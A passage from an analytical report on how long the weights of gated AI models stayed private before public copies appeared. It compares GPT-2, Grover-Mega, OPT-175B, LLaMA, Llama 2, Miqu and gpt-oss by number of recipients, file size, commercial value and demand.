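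The repositories may nevertheless have held the weights. In a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, a commenter read a size of about 65 gigabytes from one of the screenshots, far more than a configuration file takes up. According to OpenAI, the model has 117 billion parameters in a four-bit format. That comes to 58.5 gigabytes, and storing some parts at higher precision could account for the rest. So the screenshot probably showed a complete set of weights.

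It is unclear whether anyone saved the files, how long the repositories were open, or whether visitors could download the large files at all. Downloading 65 gigabytes would take about 77 minutes at the 14 megabytes a second that Wallstreetcn reported for Llama 3.1, or about five minutes at the 220 megabytes a second that Presser got from Meta's servers. One person in the Hacker News discussion asked where to get the model now that it was gone from Hugging Face, and nobody in the thread offered a copy.

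If a stranger could have downloaded the weights, even for a few minutes, a public copy existed and this was a leak. Because the only evidence is screenshots, it is safer to say that the weights were probably exposed and the configuration certainly leaked.

The distinction is important because news reports use "leak" for losses with very different consequences. A rival can learn from a leaked configuration file how the developer built a model, but still has to train its own. The same is true of leaked source code, the software that trains a model or connects it to users. Someone who uses a stolen login to reach a hosted model can do damage but never holds the weights, so the developer can still cut off access.

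The gpt-oss episode was not necessarily the only exposure of 2025 and 2026. An open repository can disappear as soon as its owner notices, and outsiders learn of it only if someone saw it in time and took a screenshot.

### How few holders it takes

One employee at one company made the model public, even though Mistral's other customers presumably kept their copies private. Selecting trustworthy customers helps only up to a point, because each company, rather than the developer, decides which of its employees can open the file.

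A launch can involve many organisations even when no outsiders have applied for access. OpenAI named 14 deployment platforms and four hardware makers that it worked with before the gpt-oss launch, and three early partners that tried out uses for the models. It did not say which of these 21 held the weights or for how long, and the lists are not complete. The repositories in the screenshots were on accounts that included OpenAI's own staff, so the files could have become visible without any partner breaking a promise.

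Such mistakes also differ from deliberate leaks in their timing. The Llama 3.1 weights appeared one day before release and the gpt-oss files at least four days before, when people upload files and set up pages. A developer could keep a model private for months and still expose it in the last week. Containment time would then depend mostly on the length of the launch schedule, whereas for Miqu it depended on when one employee chose to post a file.

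Encryption could prevent some accidental leaks. If the developer uploaded encrypted files and published the key at launch, a wrong setting on the hosting site would expose nothing usable. But companies testing the model before launch would still need the key, and so would a customer that was given the weights to use, as Mistral's was.

Private handovers also make successful containment hard to find, since neither company has a reason to announce that nothing leaked. Leaks may go unrecognised too. Users suspected that Miqu might be Mistral's because it performed so well and the poster had mentioned the prompt format, but they needed Mensch to confirm it. A mediocre model posted under an invented name could stay on Hugging Face for years without being identified.

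## Research releases that held for months: GPT-2 and OPT-175B

Three language models released only to selected researchers stayed out of public circulation for months. In 2019, OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, with no known leak before then. The same year, the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, gave its largest version to researchers on request for three to four months and then released it to everyone. Meta opened applications for OPT-175B in May 2022, and the earliest upload clearly labelled as its weights probably dates from 2023.

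These cases are weaker evidence that gating works than the months they held suggest. OpenAI may not have given the full GPT-2 weights to anyone outside the company, and it is unclear how many people received Grover. OPT-175B is the only one of the three with a published count of recipients, but it is hard to date its first public copy.

### OpenAI's four partners

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. It withheld the trained model, citing concern about malicious uses, and published a much smaller version instead. It released a medium version in May, one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

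The 264 days from GPT-2's announcement to the publication of its full weights are not a containment time, because OpenAI did not begin sharing those weights with approved recipients in February. At first, as far as anyone has reported, only people at OpenAI had them. A leak in those months would have required a thief or a disloyal employee, so the lack of a leak is evidence only of OpenAI's own security, not of how well approved recipients protect weights.

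The gate came later. In August, OpenAI named four research organisations that were analysing the unreleased model:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by GPT-2.
- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how terrorists and extremists could misuse it.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on specialised material.

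It is unclear which partners received the weights. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that partners had the model, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both, but gave no breakdown. The research topics offer some clues. An interface would have been enough for Cornell, which needed only finished text to show to people, and for many tests of bias. Austin's and Middlebury's projects involved fine-tuning, which normally requires the weights. Middlebury trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But both could have fine-tuned the smaller public versions, or OpenAI could have done the training for them. Between zero and four outside organisations therefore held the full weights, and Austin and Middlebury are the most likely to have had them.

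The terms barred partners from using the model commercially or giving it to third parties. Partners also had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before publication. A leaker would have been one of a handful of suspects, all in regular contact with OpenAI, while the LLaMA leaker could hope to go unidentified among a much larger number of applicants.

OpenAI did not publish when each partner got access. The best clue is in the Cornell researchers' appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). They asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written from the opening of a New York Times article of 21 May 2019. They date the survey on the full model's stories to 10 August in the text and to 24 July in a table. Either way, Cornell obtained the full model's output between 21 May and 10 August.

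OpenAI also said its work with partners followed the May release. If so, the first partner got access between the start of May and 10 August, and the gated period lasted between 87 and 188 days, well short of 264 days. If every partner used the interface, OpenAI made no gated release of the weights, and GPT-2 should not count as a case of successful gating.

People surveyed by Cornell, one of the partners, gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public. In November, OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model, which ended the gated period.

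### The replications of 2019

OpenAI had kept the model's weights private but had published some of the code and a paper on how it built the model. Other people could use these to train a model of the same design. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* put the number at five.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly published a replica of the full GPT-2 model. He announced the replica in June 2019 and wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. The project took him about 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros. Google gave him free computing power through a research programme, which he valued at around $43,000 in an interview for Shevlane's thesis, *Artefacts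 of Intelligence*.

Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called Leahy and described how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned toward publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, then changed his mind. The researcher argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI researchers should get used to letting each other take time over a release before more dangerous models arrived. Leahy did not want to become the famous example of someone who refused to cooperate, and he kept the weights private.

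His model would have been a poor substitute anyway. On WikiText2, one of the tests in *Addendum* of how well a model predicts text, it scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67, where lower is better. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but differences in the training setup, which he thought would be easy to fix, had spoiled the result.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the weights of OpenGPT-2, a replica of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training the replica at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that withholding GPT-2 gave little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that researchers needed such models to learn to counter machine-written text.

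Shevlane considers OpenGPT-2 slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the largest version OpenAI had published by then, based on the scores the students reported. The students told him they had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted because they did ten training runs and the first turned out best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train one model for under $10,000. He also said the Google team had asked them to publish quietly because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention.

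OpenAI probably did not count the Brown students among the groups it had spoken with. The students had emailed OpenAI's GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no answer, and they did not tell its policy team that they planned to publish. OpenAI could negotiate only with the groups it knew about, and it had no way to list everyone who could train such a model.

Several better-known groups held back. Hugging Face promised in May not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a small version of its model out of respect for OpenAI's decision, though it thought OpenAI had overstated the danger of fake news. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and released the code without the weights. Shevlane attributes some of this restraint to company structure, since managers can block a publication and worry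 about bad publicity. A university has much less power to stop two students. But in September, researchers at Salesforce, a large company, released the weights of CTRL, a text generator slightly larger than GPT-2.

None of these publications was a leak of GPT-2. OpenGPT-2 has its own weights, which the students trained on text they had collected themselves. A week after OpenGPT-2 came out, MIT Technology Review (2019) correctly reported that OpenAI had still not released the full model.

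The distinction hardly mattered to someone who just wanted to generate text of that quality. Their wait ended on 22 August, 75 days before OpenAI published the original, so OpenAI lost its exclusivity while its weights were still private. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed a malicious user by about four to seven months and calls it a partial success.

The replicas also made the last 75 days an easier test of containment. A partner who posted the full weights in mid-August, just before OpenGPT-2 came out, would have given the public something new. In October, the partner would have risked their reputation to release a slightly better version of a model anyone could already download.

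They may also have influenced OpenAI's timing. In November, OpenAI said that it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models since August. But a senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models had contributed to the decision. These accounts can both be true, because the August plan was only to publish "in a few months", which left the date open. If the employee is right, OpenAI released GPT-2 partly because similar models had made its weights less valuable, so the risk of a leak would probably have been low if OpenAI had withheld them for longer.

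### Grover's email gate

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to study how an adversary might produce fake news and how to detect it. They thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold its larger models from the research community. When they published their paper in late May 2019, they held back the largest version, Grover-Mega, which was comparable in size to the full GPT-2, but other researchers could get its weights by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers.

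Zellers vetted applicants himself. He told Shevlane that he searched for their names on Google, and that a real-looking name and a university address perhaps helped. Shevlane reasonably calls the process "very insecure". Meta's checks on LLaMA applicants were more formal, yet LLaMA leaked within a week.

There is no known leak of Grover-Mega. Its developers made it public in September 2019, explaining that they saw little harm in doing so because several months had passed and other large language models had become public. The weights had been gated for 93 to 132 days, depending on the exact dates in late May and September. As with GPT-2, the developers ended the restriction themselves, so these figures are minimum containment times.

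Despite the weak vetting, no leak of Grover-Mega is known, perhaps because the people who asked for it were honest researchers who had no wish to post it. A copy may also have circulated unnoticed. The number of recipients would help separate these explanations, because the absence of a leak is much less surprising with ten recipients than with several hundred, but if Zellers kept a count, it isn't public.

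Other material the team had released also made it less worthwhile to leak its largest model, which was gated. The training code for Grover was public from the start, and it supplied much of what two outsiders, Gokaslan and Cohen, needed to build a rival to GPT-2. They adapted the code to train OpenGPT-2.

The team had also published its detectors, including the largest, which judge whether a person or a machine wrote an article. Each detector was adapted from a Grover generator, and Shevlane raises the question of whether an attacker could recover the generator from its detector. If this was possible, the gate offered even less protection than it appeared to, but it is unclear whether anyone tried.

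The table sets out the order of events. Cornell's date is the latest possible one.

| Date in 2019 | Event | Days since GPT-2's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes the smallest version | 0 |
| Late May | Grover's makers offer the largest version to researchers by email | About 100 |
| 6 June | Leahy announces his replica | 112 |
| 10 August | Cornell has text from the full GPT-2 | 177 |
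| 22 August | Gokaslan and Cohen publish OpenGPT-2 | 189 |
| September | Salesforce publishes CTRL; Grover's makers publish the largest version | 199 to 228 |
| 5 November | OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 | 264 |

### OPT-175B

Meta's release had many more recipients. The company announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 3 May 2022 in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Researchers could apply for the weights under a noncommercial licence, and anyone could download the smaller models in the series. From 23 June, these included one with 66 billion parameters, according to Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available*. Leahy, by then a founder of the research group EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that releasing the largest model only on request "falls short of truly open".

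Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reports that by 26 July, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access and Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories. Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had a university or industry laboratory email address, and described their planned research in detail. Staff then checked each request by hand before sending a download link.

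Dividing the 668 approvals by the 4,500 requests gives about 15%, but this isn't a true acceptance rate. Meta counted requests from both individuals and institutions but counted approvals by entity, so several requests from one university could have produced one approval. Some applicants were probably also still waiting, since Meta said it was expanding access gradually.

The number of people who could open the file is also unknown. If three people at each entity worked with the model, about 2,000 people had access by late July. With ten at each, almost 7,000 did. Meta was still approving applicants, so the total was presumably higher by the time a public copy appeared.

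In the Hugging Face repository *OPT-175B-NumPy*, Neko-Institute-of-Science uploaded what the repository's history describes as the OPT-175B weights, converted to a different file format. A converted copy still counts as a copy, as a quantised one does.

The weights were probably uploaded between February and October 2023, but the exact date isn't known. In October 2024, Hugging Face labelled every change to the repository "over 1 year ago", so the upload happened in October 2023 or earlier. The uploader also added instructions for FlexGen, a program for running large language models on limited hardware, which came out in February 2023. They most likely converted the weights for use with FlexGen, but they could have added the instructions later to files uploaded in late 2022, which would also fit the label.

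An upload between the start of February and the end of October 2023 would mean the weights stayed contained for 274 to 546 days from 3 May 2022, or roughly nine to eighteen months. The low end is about 39 times as long as LLaMA's seven days.

An earlier repository could shorten this period considerably. On 3 October 2022, lbourdois (2022) proposed adding three lines of description to a repository called "opt-175b-resharded" in *Upload README.md with huggingface_hub*. Resharding a model means dividing its weights into a different number of files, so the name suggests that somebody had prepared the full model for upload. If the repository held publicly downloadable weights, OPT-175B stayed contained for at most 153 days, and possibly much less, because the repository may have existed for some time before October.

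There is no good evidence that the resharded repository contained the OPT-175B weights. A repository's page can be visible even if the repository is empty or its owner has restricted the files, and its name is weak evidence of its contents. For example, the user intlsy uploaded 1.38 megabytes of settings and supporting files to a repository called *opt-175b-hyperparam*, a name that someone could easily take for the model. The weights themselves would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nine to eighteen months is a reasonable estimate of the containment time, but it will remain uncertain until someone establishes what the resharded repository contained.

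It is also doubtful whether the 2023 upload was a leak. Meta's licence for OPT-175B lists distribution among the things recipients must not do, but the same list includes using, modifying and copying the model, which Meta had approved researchers to do. The clause must therefore restrict these activities only for certain purposes or in certain circumstances, and may have allowed a free upload for noncommercial research. The uploader included a copy of the licence with the weights, so they might have believed they were following it.

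If the licence did allow the upload, OPT-175B became public without a leak, as Llama 3.1 did through third-party uploads. Its containment time would be the same, but the case would be weak evidence of how often approved recipients break their promises.

OPT-175B's weights probably stayed private for so long because few people outside the approved group wanted them badly enough to go looking, especially when they could download the smaller OPT models without applying. Meta's vetting is probably not the reason, since LLaMA leaked despite similar checks.

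### When nobody has found a copy

A public copy of a gated model can easily go unnoticed. By October 2024, converted OPT-175B weights had been on an open website for at least a year and had six likes. Someone who looked for leaks only in the news could have recorded that OPT-175B stayed contained.

The absence of a known leak is better evidence that a model stayed contained if people would probably have noticed a leak. Suppose that half of all gated models leak, in a group of 100 famous models and a group of 100 obscure ones. People notice 48 of the 50 leaks among the famous models, so 52 have no known leak, and 50 of those (96%) are contained. People notice only 10 of the 50 leaks among the obscure models, so 90 have no known leak, but only 50 of those (56%) are contained. The obscure models look safer even though just as many of them leaked.

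GPT-2 was closer to the famous group. Journalists wrote about OpenAI's decision throughout 2019, and other researchers were competing to reproduce the model, so a leak of the original before August would probably have attracted attention. After OpenGPT-2 came out that month, a leak would have been less newsworthy. It would also have been harder to recognise, because people could no longer assume that convincing machine-written text came from OpenAI's model.

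OpenAI monitored how people used GPT-2 and reported in November 2019 that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, while acknowledging that it "cannot be aware of all threats". But monitoring for misuse could miss leaked copies of the weights. If a researcher had quietly passed the file to a colleague, or a foreign laboratory had obtained the weights to study them, there would have been no spam or propaganda for OpenAI to find.

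Grover-Mega is closer to the obscure group. Zellers told Shevlane that he was not worried about the model because he thought the public detectors were a good enough defence. He therefore had little reason to search for leaked copies, and few other people knew to look.

The same difficulty affects gated releases that are still under way. In November 2024, Google DeepMind began offering academic researchers the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, on request. If the gate held until October 2026, it would have lasted about 23 months, longer than the highest estimate for OPT-175B. A lack of press reports about a leak would be weak evidence that the gate had held. Stronger evidence would require a count of the people Google DeepMind approved and a search of hosting sites and file-sharing networks by someone able to recognise a renamed,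 converted or quantised copy.

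## Recipients, size, commercial value and demand compared

The nine releases covered so far differ in who held the weights, how large the files were, what the model was worth and how many people wanted it. Any of these differences could explain why LLaMA leaked after a week while OPT-175B probably stayed private for nine months or more.

In the table, a question mark follows every uncertain figure. Most sizes are estimates based on parameter counts. The numbers of data-centre chips are minimums, calculated by dividing the file size by 80 gigabytes, the memory of a common chip.

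| Model | Containment time | Approved recipients | File size | Hardware to run it | Public release planned? | Signs of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 7 days (?); under 12 | About 1,000 people (?) | 2 to 4 GB | Consumer card | Yes, "soon" | Over 10,000 beta testers |
| LLaMA | 7 days (?) | No public figure | 236 GB for four sizes | Large consumer card (smallest); 2 chips (largest) | No | Over 100,000 requests in five months, mostly after the leak |
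| SDXL 0.9 | 14 days (?) | No public figure | 13 to 26 GB | Consumer card | Yes, within a month | Nearly 7,000 beta testers |
| Miqu | At most 123 days | "A few selected customers" (?) | 35 GB at four bits (?) | Two large consumer cards (?) | No | Users tested and converted it within days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Unknown; leaked a day before release | Several companies | 820 GB | 11 chips | Yes | Press and newsletter coverage within a day |
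| gpt-oss-120b | Unknown; leak unconfirmed | No public figure | 65 GB | 1 chip | Yes | Strangers spotted the files before launch |
| GPT-2 (full) | No known leak in 87 to 188 days | 0 to 4 organisations | 3 to 6 GB | Consumer card | Yes, date open | More than five groups trained replicas |
| Grover-Mega | No known leak in 93 to 132 days | No public figure | 3 to 6 GB | Consumer card | Unclear | Few |
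| OPT-175B | 274 to 546 days (?); under 153 if an earlier repository held the weights | 668 entities by July 2022 | 350 GB | 5 chips | No date | Over 4,500 requests in 12 weeks; 6 likes for the copy |

### Recipients

If every recipient is another chance of a leak, gates with more recipients should fail sooner. GPT-2 fits this best, since OpenAI gave the full weights to at most four organisations and there is no known leak. OPT-175B fits it worst, since Meta had approved 668 entities within 12 weeks but the first clearly labelled copy probably appeared many months later. Miqu also fits poorly if Mistral really had only a few customers, because an employee at one of them leaked it.

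Only GPT-2, OPT-175B and Stable Diffusion have even a rough count of recipients, and three cases are too few to establish a correlation. If the number of recipients had no effect, the three containment times would be equally likely to fall in any of six orders. There would therefore be a one in six chance that the model with the most recipients stayed contained for the shortest time and the model with the fewest for the longest. The chance of such a perfect ranking would fall to one in 24 with four models and one in 120 with five.

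The three models can't be clearly ranked by how long their weights stayed contained. OpenAI ended GPT-2's gated period after at most 188 days by publishing the weights, so it is unknown whether they would otherwise have stayed contained longer than OPT-175B's.

The counts also use different units, people for Stable Diffusion and entities for OPT-175B. Taken at face value, they fit the theory, since Stable Diffusion had more recipients and leaked sooner. But if three people at each entity could open the OPT-175B files, about 2,000 people had access, twice as many as for Stable Diffusion, and the comparison would be evidence against the theory.

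The recipient count for Stable Diffusion may also be too high. ActuIA reports that Stability AI announced on 10 August 2022 that it would make the model available to about 1,000 researchers. This wording suggests a plan, and if the company was still giving researchers access when the weights leaked about a week later, fewer people had them. ActuIA's date does strengthen the case that gated access began on 10 August.

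### When almost everyone gets in

Llama 2 is at the high end of this comparison. Meta released it on 18 July 2023 in three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Applicants still had to fill in a form and wait, but the terms kept few people out. Companies could use the model commercially, and only those with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, but Meta did not say what share of applicants it approved.

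Ungated copies of Llama 2 appeared on the day of its release, 18 July 2023. A press-release service stamped its copy of Meta's (2023) announcement 10:00 that morning. The commit history of *Llama-2-7B-GGML* (TheBloke, 2023) shows that a version of the 7-billion-parameter model, converted to run on ordinary computers, was uploaded the same day. The upload came within 14 hours of the announcement if both sites use the same time zone, and within about a day if they don't.

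Llama 2's weights probably stayed contained for only a few hours. In *Llama 2*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, the programmer Simon Willison said he had downloaded a copy to his laptop "this afternoon" and that it worked. Willison (2023) confirms on his blog that the episode was recorded on 18 July. By 4:04 the next morning, he had linked to instructions for downloading and running the 13-billion-parameter version.

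The application form for the official copy on Hugging Face gave an expected wait of one to two days for a decision. Willison called the waiting list "kind of stupid" and predicted that every version would be available without it within 48 hours. The form still gave Meta the names of the people who used it and their explicit agreement to the licence, which may have been all the company wanted.

Meta (2023) granted Llama 2 licensees the right to "reproduce, distribute, copy" the weights, so the copies were not leaks, although Willison called them that. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running such models on home computers, noticed the change in terms and replaced their warning against sharing the files with a link to TheBloke's copies (niansa, 2023, *Obtaining LLaMA 2 instructions*).

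Llama 2 therefore gives a rough minimum for containment time. When thousands of people can get the weights, many more want them and nobody risks anything by posting them, a public copy appears in less than a day. The first LLaMA, whose recipients had no permission to post the weights, took a week. The licence may not account for all of that difference, because by Llama 2's release in July many people already knew how to convert the files. Later gates also don't all work like Llama 2's, since Meta refused at least one applicant for SAM 3.1.

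### Size

A larger model takes longer to transfer and costs more to run. The delay and the expense affect different people, and only the expense seems large enough to matter.

Wallstreetcn reported a download speed of 14 megabytes a second for Llama 3.1. At that speed, Stable Diffusion would take under five minutes to download, the four LLaMA models about five hours, OPT-175B about seven hours and Llama 3.1 405B just over 16 hours. A project page on GitHub (2023) gives a measured speed of around 11 megabytes a second for the LLaMA torrent on 4 March 2023, and an estimated download time of about six hours. Those figures imply a download of some 238 gigabytes, almost exactly the expected total for all four models. The torrent therefore probably held the full set by then, even if the first torrent held only two sizes.

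Whoever posts the weights has to upload at least one complete copy, and home connections usually upload more slowly than they download. At 2.5 megabytes a second, uploading OPT-175B would take 39 hours and Llama 3.1 405B almost four days. These times are too short to explain a delay of nine months, and a recipient at a university would probably have a faster connection.

The hardware needed to run the models differs much more. Stable Diffusion needed a gaming computer. A user quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact* loaded the smallest LLaMA in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the largest consumer cards of the time had just enough. OPT-175B needs at least five data-centre chips to hold the weights alone, so probably very few people could run it at home. In DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-Free*, Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI said he would love to use it but that "few research labs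 actually have the infrastructure to run this model".

Quantising OPT-175B to four bits would shrink it to about 88 gigabytes, still more than three large consumer graphics cards can hold. In February 2023, shortly before LLaMA's release, FlexGen made it possible to run the model on less hardware.

OPT-175B is thus the best evidence that size protects a model from leaking, and Llama 3.1 405B is the best evidence against it. Llama 3.1 405B was more than twice as large and even fewer people could run it, yet it still leaked. But the leak was probably accidental, and a wrong privacy setting exposes a large file as easily as a small one. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a recipient would deliberately post a model that hardly anyone can use.

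Small size is not enough to cause a leak either. GPT-2 and Grover-Mega were tiny by later standards, and neither is known to have leaked.

### Commercial value

A model can be worth a lot to its developer and little to hobbyists, or the reverse. These two kinds of value give people different reasons to copy it.

Developers rarely share the weights of the models that earn them the most, even with selected recipients. When LLaMA leaked, Vice noted that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were keeping their newest models behind interfaces. The table therefore mostly covers models whose developers could tolerate a leak. Stability AI was about to release both of its models publicly, as was Meta with Llama 3.1. Miqu is the closest to a commercial product, because Mistral had made it for early work with customers, but it was already an old model when it leaked. Because the models vary so little in commercial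 value, the table can't show what would happen to a gated model worth billions.

A rival would gain most from a copy that nobody else had, because a public copy gives every other competitor the same advantage. A company that built a product on leaked weights would also risk a lawsuit. Rivals could learn a lot about LLaMA without the weights. A host of Latent Space recalled that Meta's paper had described the training data so precisely that the RedPajama project reproduced the recipe line by line. Meta disclosed much less about the data for Llama 2.

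Hobbyists get a model that they can run privately, alter and use without paying. They valued this even with SDXL 0.9, which they could have had for free by waiting three weeks, so a model's price is a poor guide to how much hobbyists want it.

The leaker gets almost none of this value. There is no sign that anyone who posted weights in these cases earned money from it. A recipient who wanted money would do better to sell the file privately, because a free public copy would destroy its price. High commercial value may therefore encourage secret copying, which does not end containment as counted here, more than public leaks.

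A leaker can earn gratitude with little apparent risk of punishment. Analytics India Magazine reported that 4chan users welcomed the LLaMA leak and that Meta had taken no visible action in the days after it, although the leaker had apparently left identifying information in the files. Mistral's chief executive responded to the Miqu leak by suggesting that the poster credit the company. The customer whose employee leaked Miqu may have punished that employee privately, but a future leaker would not know that.

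Miqu is the best evidence that commercial value attracts leaks, since it was a capable model that outsiders couldn't get any other way. But people also leaked Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 days or weeks before they became free, which is the best evidence against this idea.

### Demand

Access requests are the most direct measure of demand. Meta AI received over 4,500 for OPT-175B in its first 84 days, or about 54 a day. Meta reported 100,000 for LLaMA, which came in over 144 days, or almost 700 a day. Llama 2 had more than 21,000 a day in its first week. Compared with OPT-175B, daily requests were about 13 times as high for LLaMA and about 400 times as high for Llama 2.

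The leak probably inflated the LLaMA figure, though. Meta did not publish the number of requests in the first week, which would be needed to test whether demand caused the leak.

Request counts also combine people who got access with people who were kept waiting. Applicants wanted OPT-175B for tasks such as designing proteins, moderating online platforms and proving lemmas, and once Meta approved them, they had no use for a public copy. Pressure for a leak should come from people still without access, and in OPT-175B's case many of them could make do with the smaller models that anyone could download.

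An existing community of users may matter more than the number of applicants. People who had used Stable Diffusion for almost a year were waiting for SDXL 0.9 and had software and sharing sites ready for it. Thousands of people were already running models derived from Llama 2 at home when Miqu appeared, so they needed only hours or days to test it. No comparable community existed in 2022 for a language model the size of OPT-175B.

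The uptake of copies points the same way. By October 2024, the OPT-175B copy posted by Neko-Institute-of-Science had six likes on Hugging Face. Three ungated copies of Llama 2 had almost 200 times as many between them:

- The 7-billion-parameter chat version from TheBloke (2023) had 811.
- TheBloke's copy of the plain 7-billion-parameter version had 215.
- Nous Research's *Llama-2-7b-hf* had 148. Featherless AI's *NousResearch/Llama-2-7b-hf* (2023) also dates that copy to the day of release.

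Likes are a crude measure, and these counts date from different times. They also reflect demand in 2023 and 2024 more than in 2022. When the OPT-175B copy went up, people could probably already get LLaMA, and perhaps Llama 2, which were better and much easier to run. Someone who wanted OPT-175B in June 2022 would therefore have had little reason to like a copy of it a year later.

GPT-2 is the best example of high demand not leading to a leak. Several groups wanted the full model enough to build replicas, yet there is no known leak of the original. Demand can't cause a leak when hardly anyone outside the company has the weights.

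### OPT-175B against LLaMA

OPT-175B and LLaMA are the most closely matched pair in the table. Meta built both to generate text and released them 297 days apart. In both cases it asked researchers to apply through a form, accepted them individually, sent them a download link and allowed only noncommercial use. Yet if the 2023 upload of OPT-175B was its first public copy, that model stayed private at least 39 times as long as LLaMA.

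Luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two gates, but it can't be ruled out, particularly since this pair stands out partly because its times are so different. If both gates had the same risk of a leak, constant from day to day, the chance that one chosen gate would hold at least *r* times as long as the other is 1 / (1 + *r*). With *r* = 39, that is one in 40, or one in 20 if either model could have been the one that held. If the disputed repository of October 2022 did contain the OPT-175B weights, *r* is at most 22 and the chances are at least one in 23 and about one in 11.5.

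If the risk did differ, there are too many candidates for the cause:

| | OPT-175B | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | May 2022, before ChatGPT | February 2023, three months after ChatGPT |
| Behind the gate | Only the largest model | All four sizes |
| Smallest gated model | 350 GB | 14 GB |
| Quality | About level with GPT-3 | Better than GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested |
| Screening | Manual, with priority for published researchers | Case by case |
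| Recipients | 668 entities after 12 weeks | No public figure |

The most important difference seems to be which models were restricted. Anyone could download OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters from the start, so a leak could have added only the one model that almost nobody could run. Every LLaMA model required approval, even the smallest. Meta had designed the LLaMA models to be small and capable so that researchers without much computing power could study them, which made them just as suitable for everyone else.

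LLaMA was also a better model than OPT-175B. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA beat GPT-3 on every task in Meta's tests, DeepMind's Chinchilla on all but one and Google's much larger PaLM on all but two. OPT-175B only matched GPT-3, which people could already use through OpenAI's interface. ChatGPT made millions of people curious about language models in the months between the releases of OPT-175B and LLaMA.

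Chance differences between recipients may also have mattered. Perhaps the person who leaked LLaMA would have leaked OPT-175B too, but never applied for it. The two leaks may not be independent, either. According to Vice, LLaMA's leak was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked. If the OPT-175B upload came after March 2023, the uploader had seen thousands of people share another of Meta's research models with few consequences.

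### Factors that move together

The four factors are hard to separate because they influence each other. A model small enough to run on cheap hardware attracts more applicants, and the developer approves more recipients. A developer who expects to sell a model restricts it to a few customers, which makes outsiders more eager to try it. LLaMA was easy to run and widely wanted, and OPT-175B was neither, so comparing them can't show which of those differences mattered.

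Only models that were hard to run but in demand, or easy to run but not in demand, can help separate the effects of hardware and demand. Llama 3.1 405B was hard to run but widely wanted, and it leaked. Grover-Mega was easy to run but attracted little interest, and there is no known leak. These two cases are weak evidence that running costs matter mainly because they reduce demand, since Llama 3.1 probably leaked by accident and Grover-Mega may have leaked unnoticed.

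Based on these cases and GPT-2, it seems most plausible that a deliberate leak needs both a fair number of holders and an eager audience, and that an accidental leak can happen without either. Nine cases can't confirm this, especially as the number of recipients is missing for most of them.

### Which leaks get noticed

The way people find leaks may also make demand look more important than it is. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD runs a monitor that automatically gathers AI incidents from reputable news sources, so it can only find leaks that reporters chose to cover. The database's own entry on the Stable Diffusion leak exists because users made celebrity deepfakes with the model.

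If reporters cover leaks of popular models more often than other leaks, cases compiled from the news can make demand appear to affect leaks even when it doesn't. In a hypothetical set of 100 gated models, many people want 20 and few people want the other 80. A quarter of each group leaks, which makes 5 leaks of wanted models and 20 of the others. Reporters cover 4 of the 5 and 2 of the 20. Someone compiling cases from the news would then find that 20% of the wanted models leaked but only 2.5% of the others, and might conclude that demand makes a leak eight times as likely.

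Missed copies also distort dates. Thousands of people were looking for LLaMA, so the first working link made news within days. Hardly anyone was looking for OPT-175B, so its measured containment time depends on which old repositories someone later happened to find. A model in lower demand is likely to have a later first *known* copy, even if its actual first copy appeared just as quickly.

This bias affects the comparison between OPT-175B and LLaMA. Part of the gap between LLaMA's seven days and OPT-175B's nine months may reflect a difference in how much attention the two models received. Attention is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if a copy of OPT-175B had appeared in the first week and gone unnoticed for months, that would itself show how little demand there was.

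A fairer sample would include every gated model on a hosting site on a given date, listed before anyone knew which would leak. Researchers could then search for copies of each one at fixed intervals, with equal effort for well-known and obscure models, and ask the developers how many people they had approved for access.

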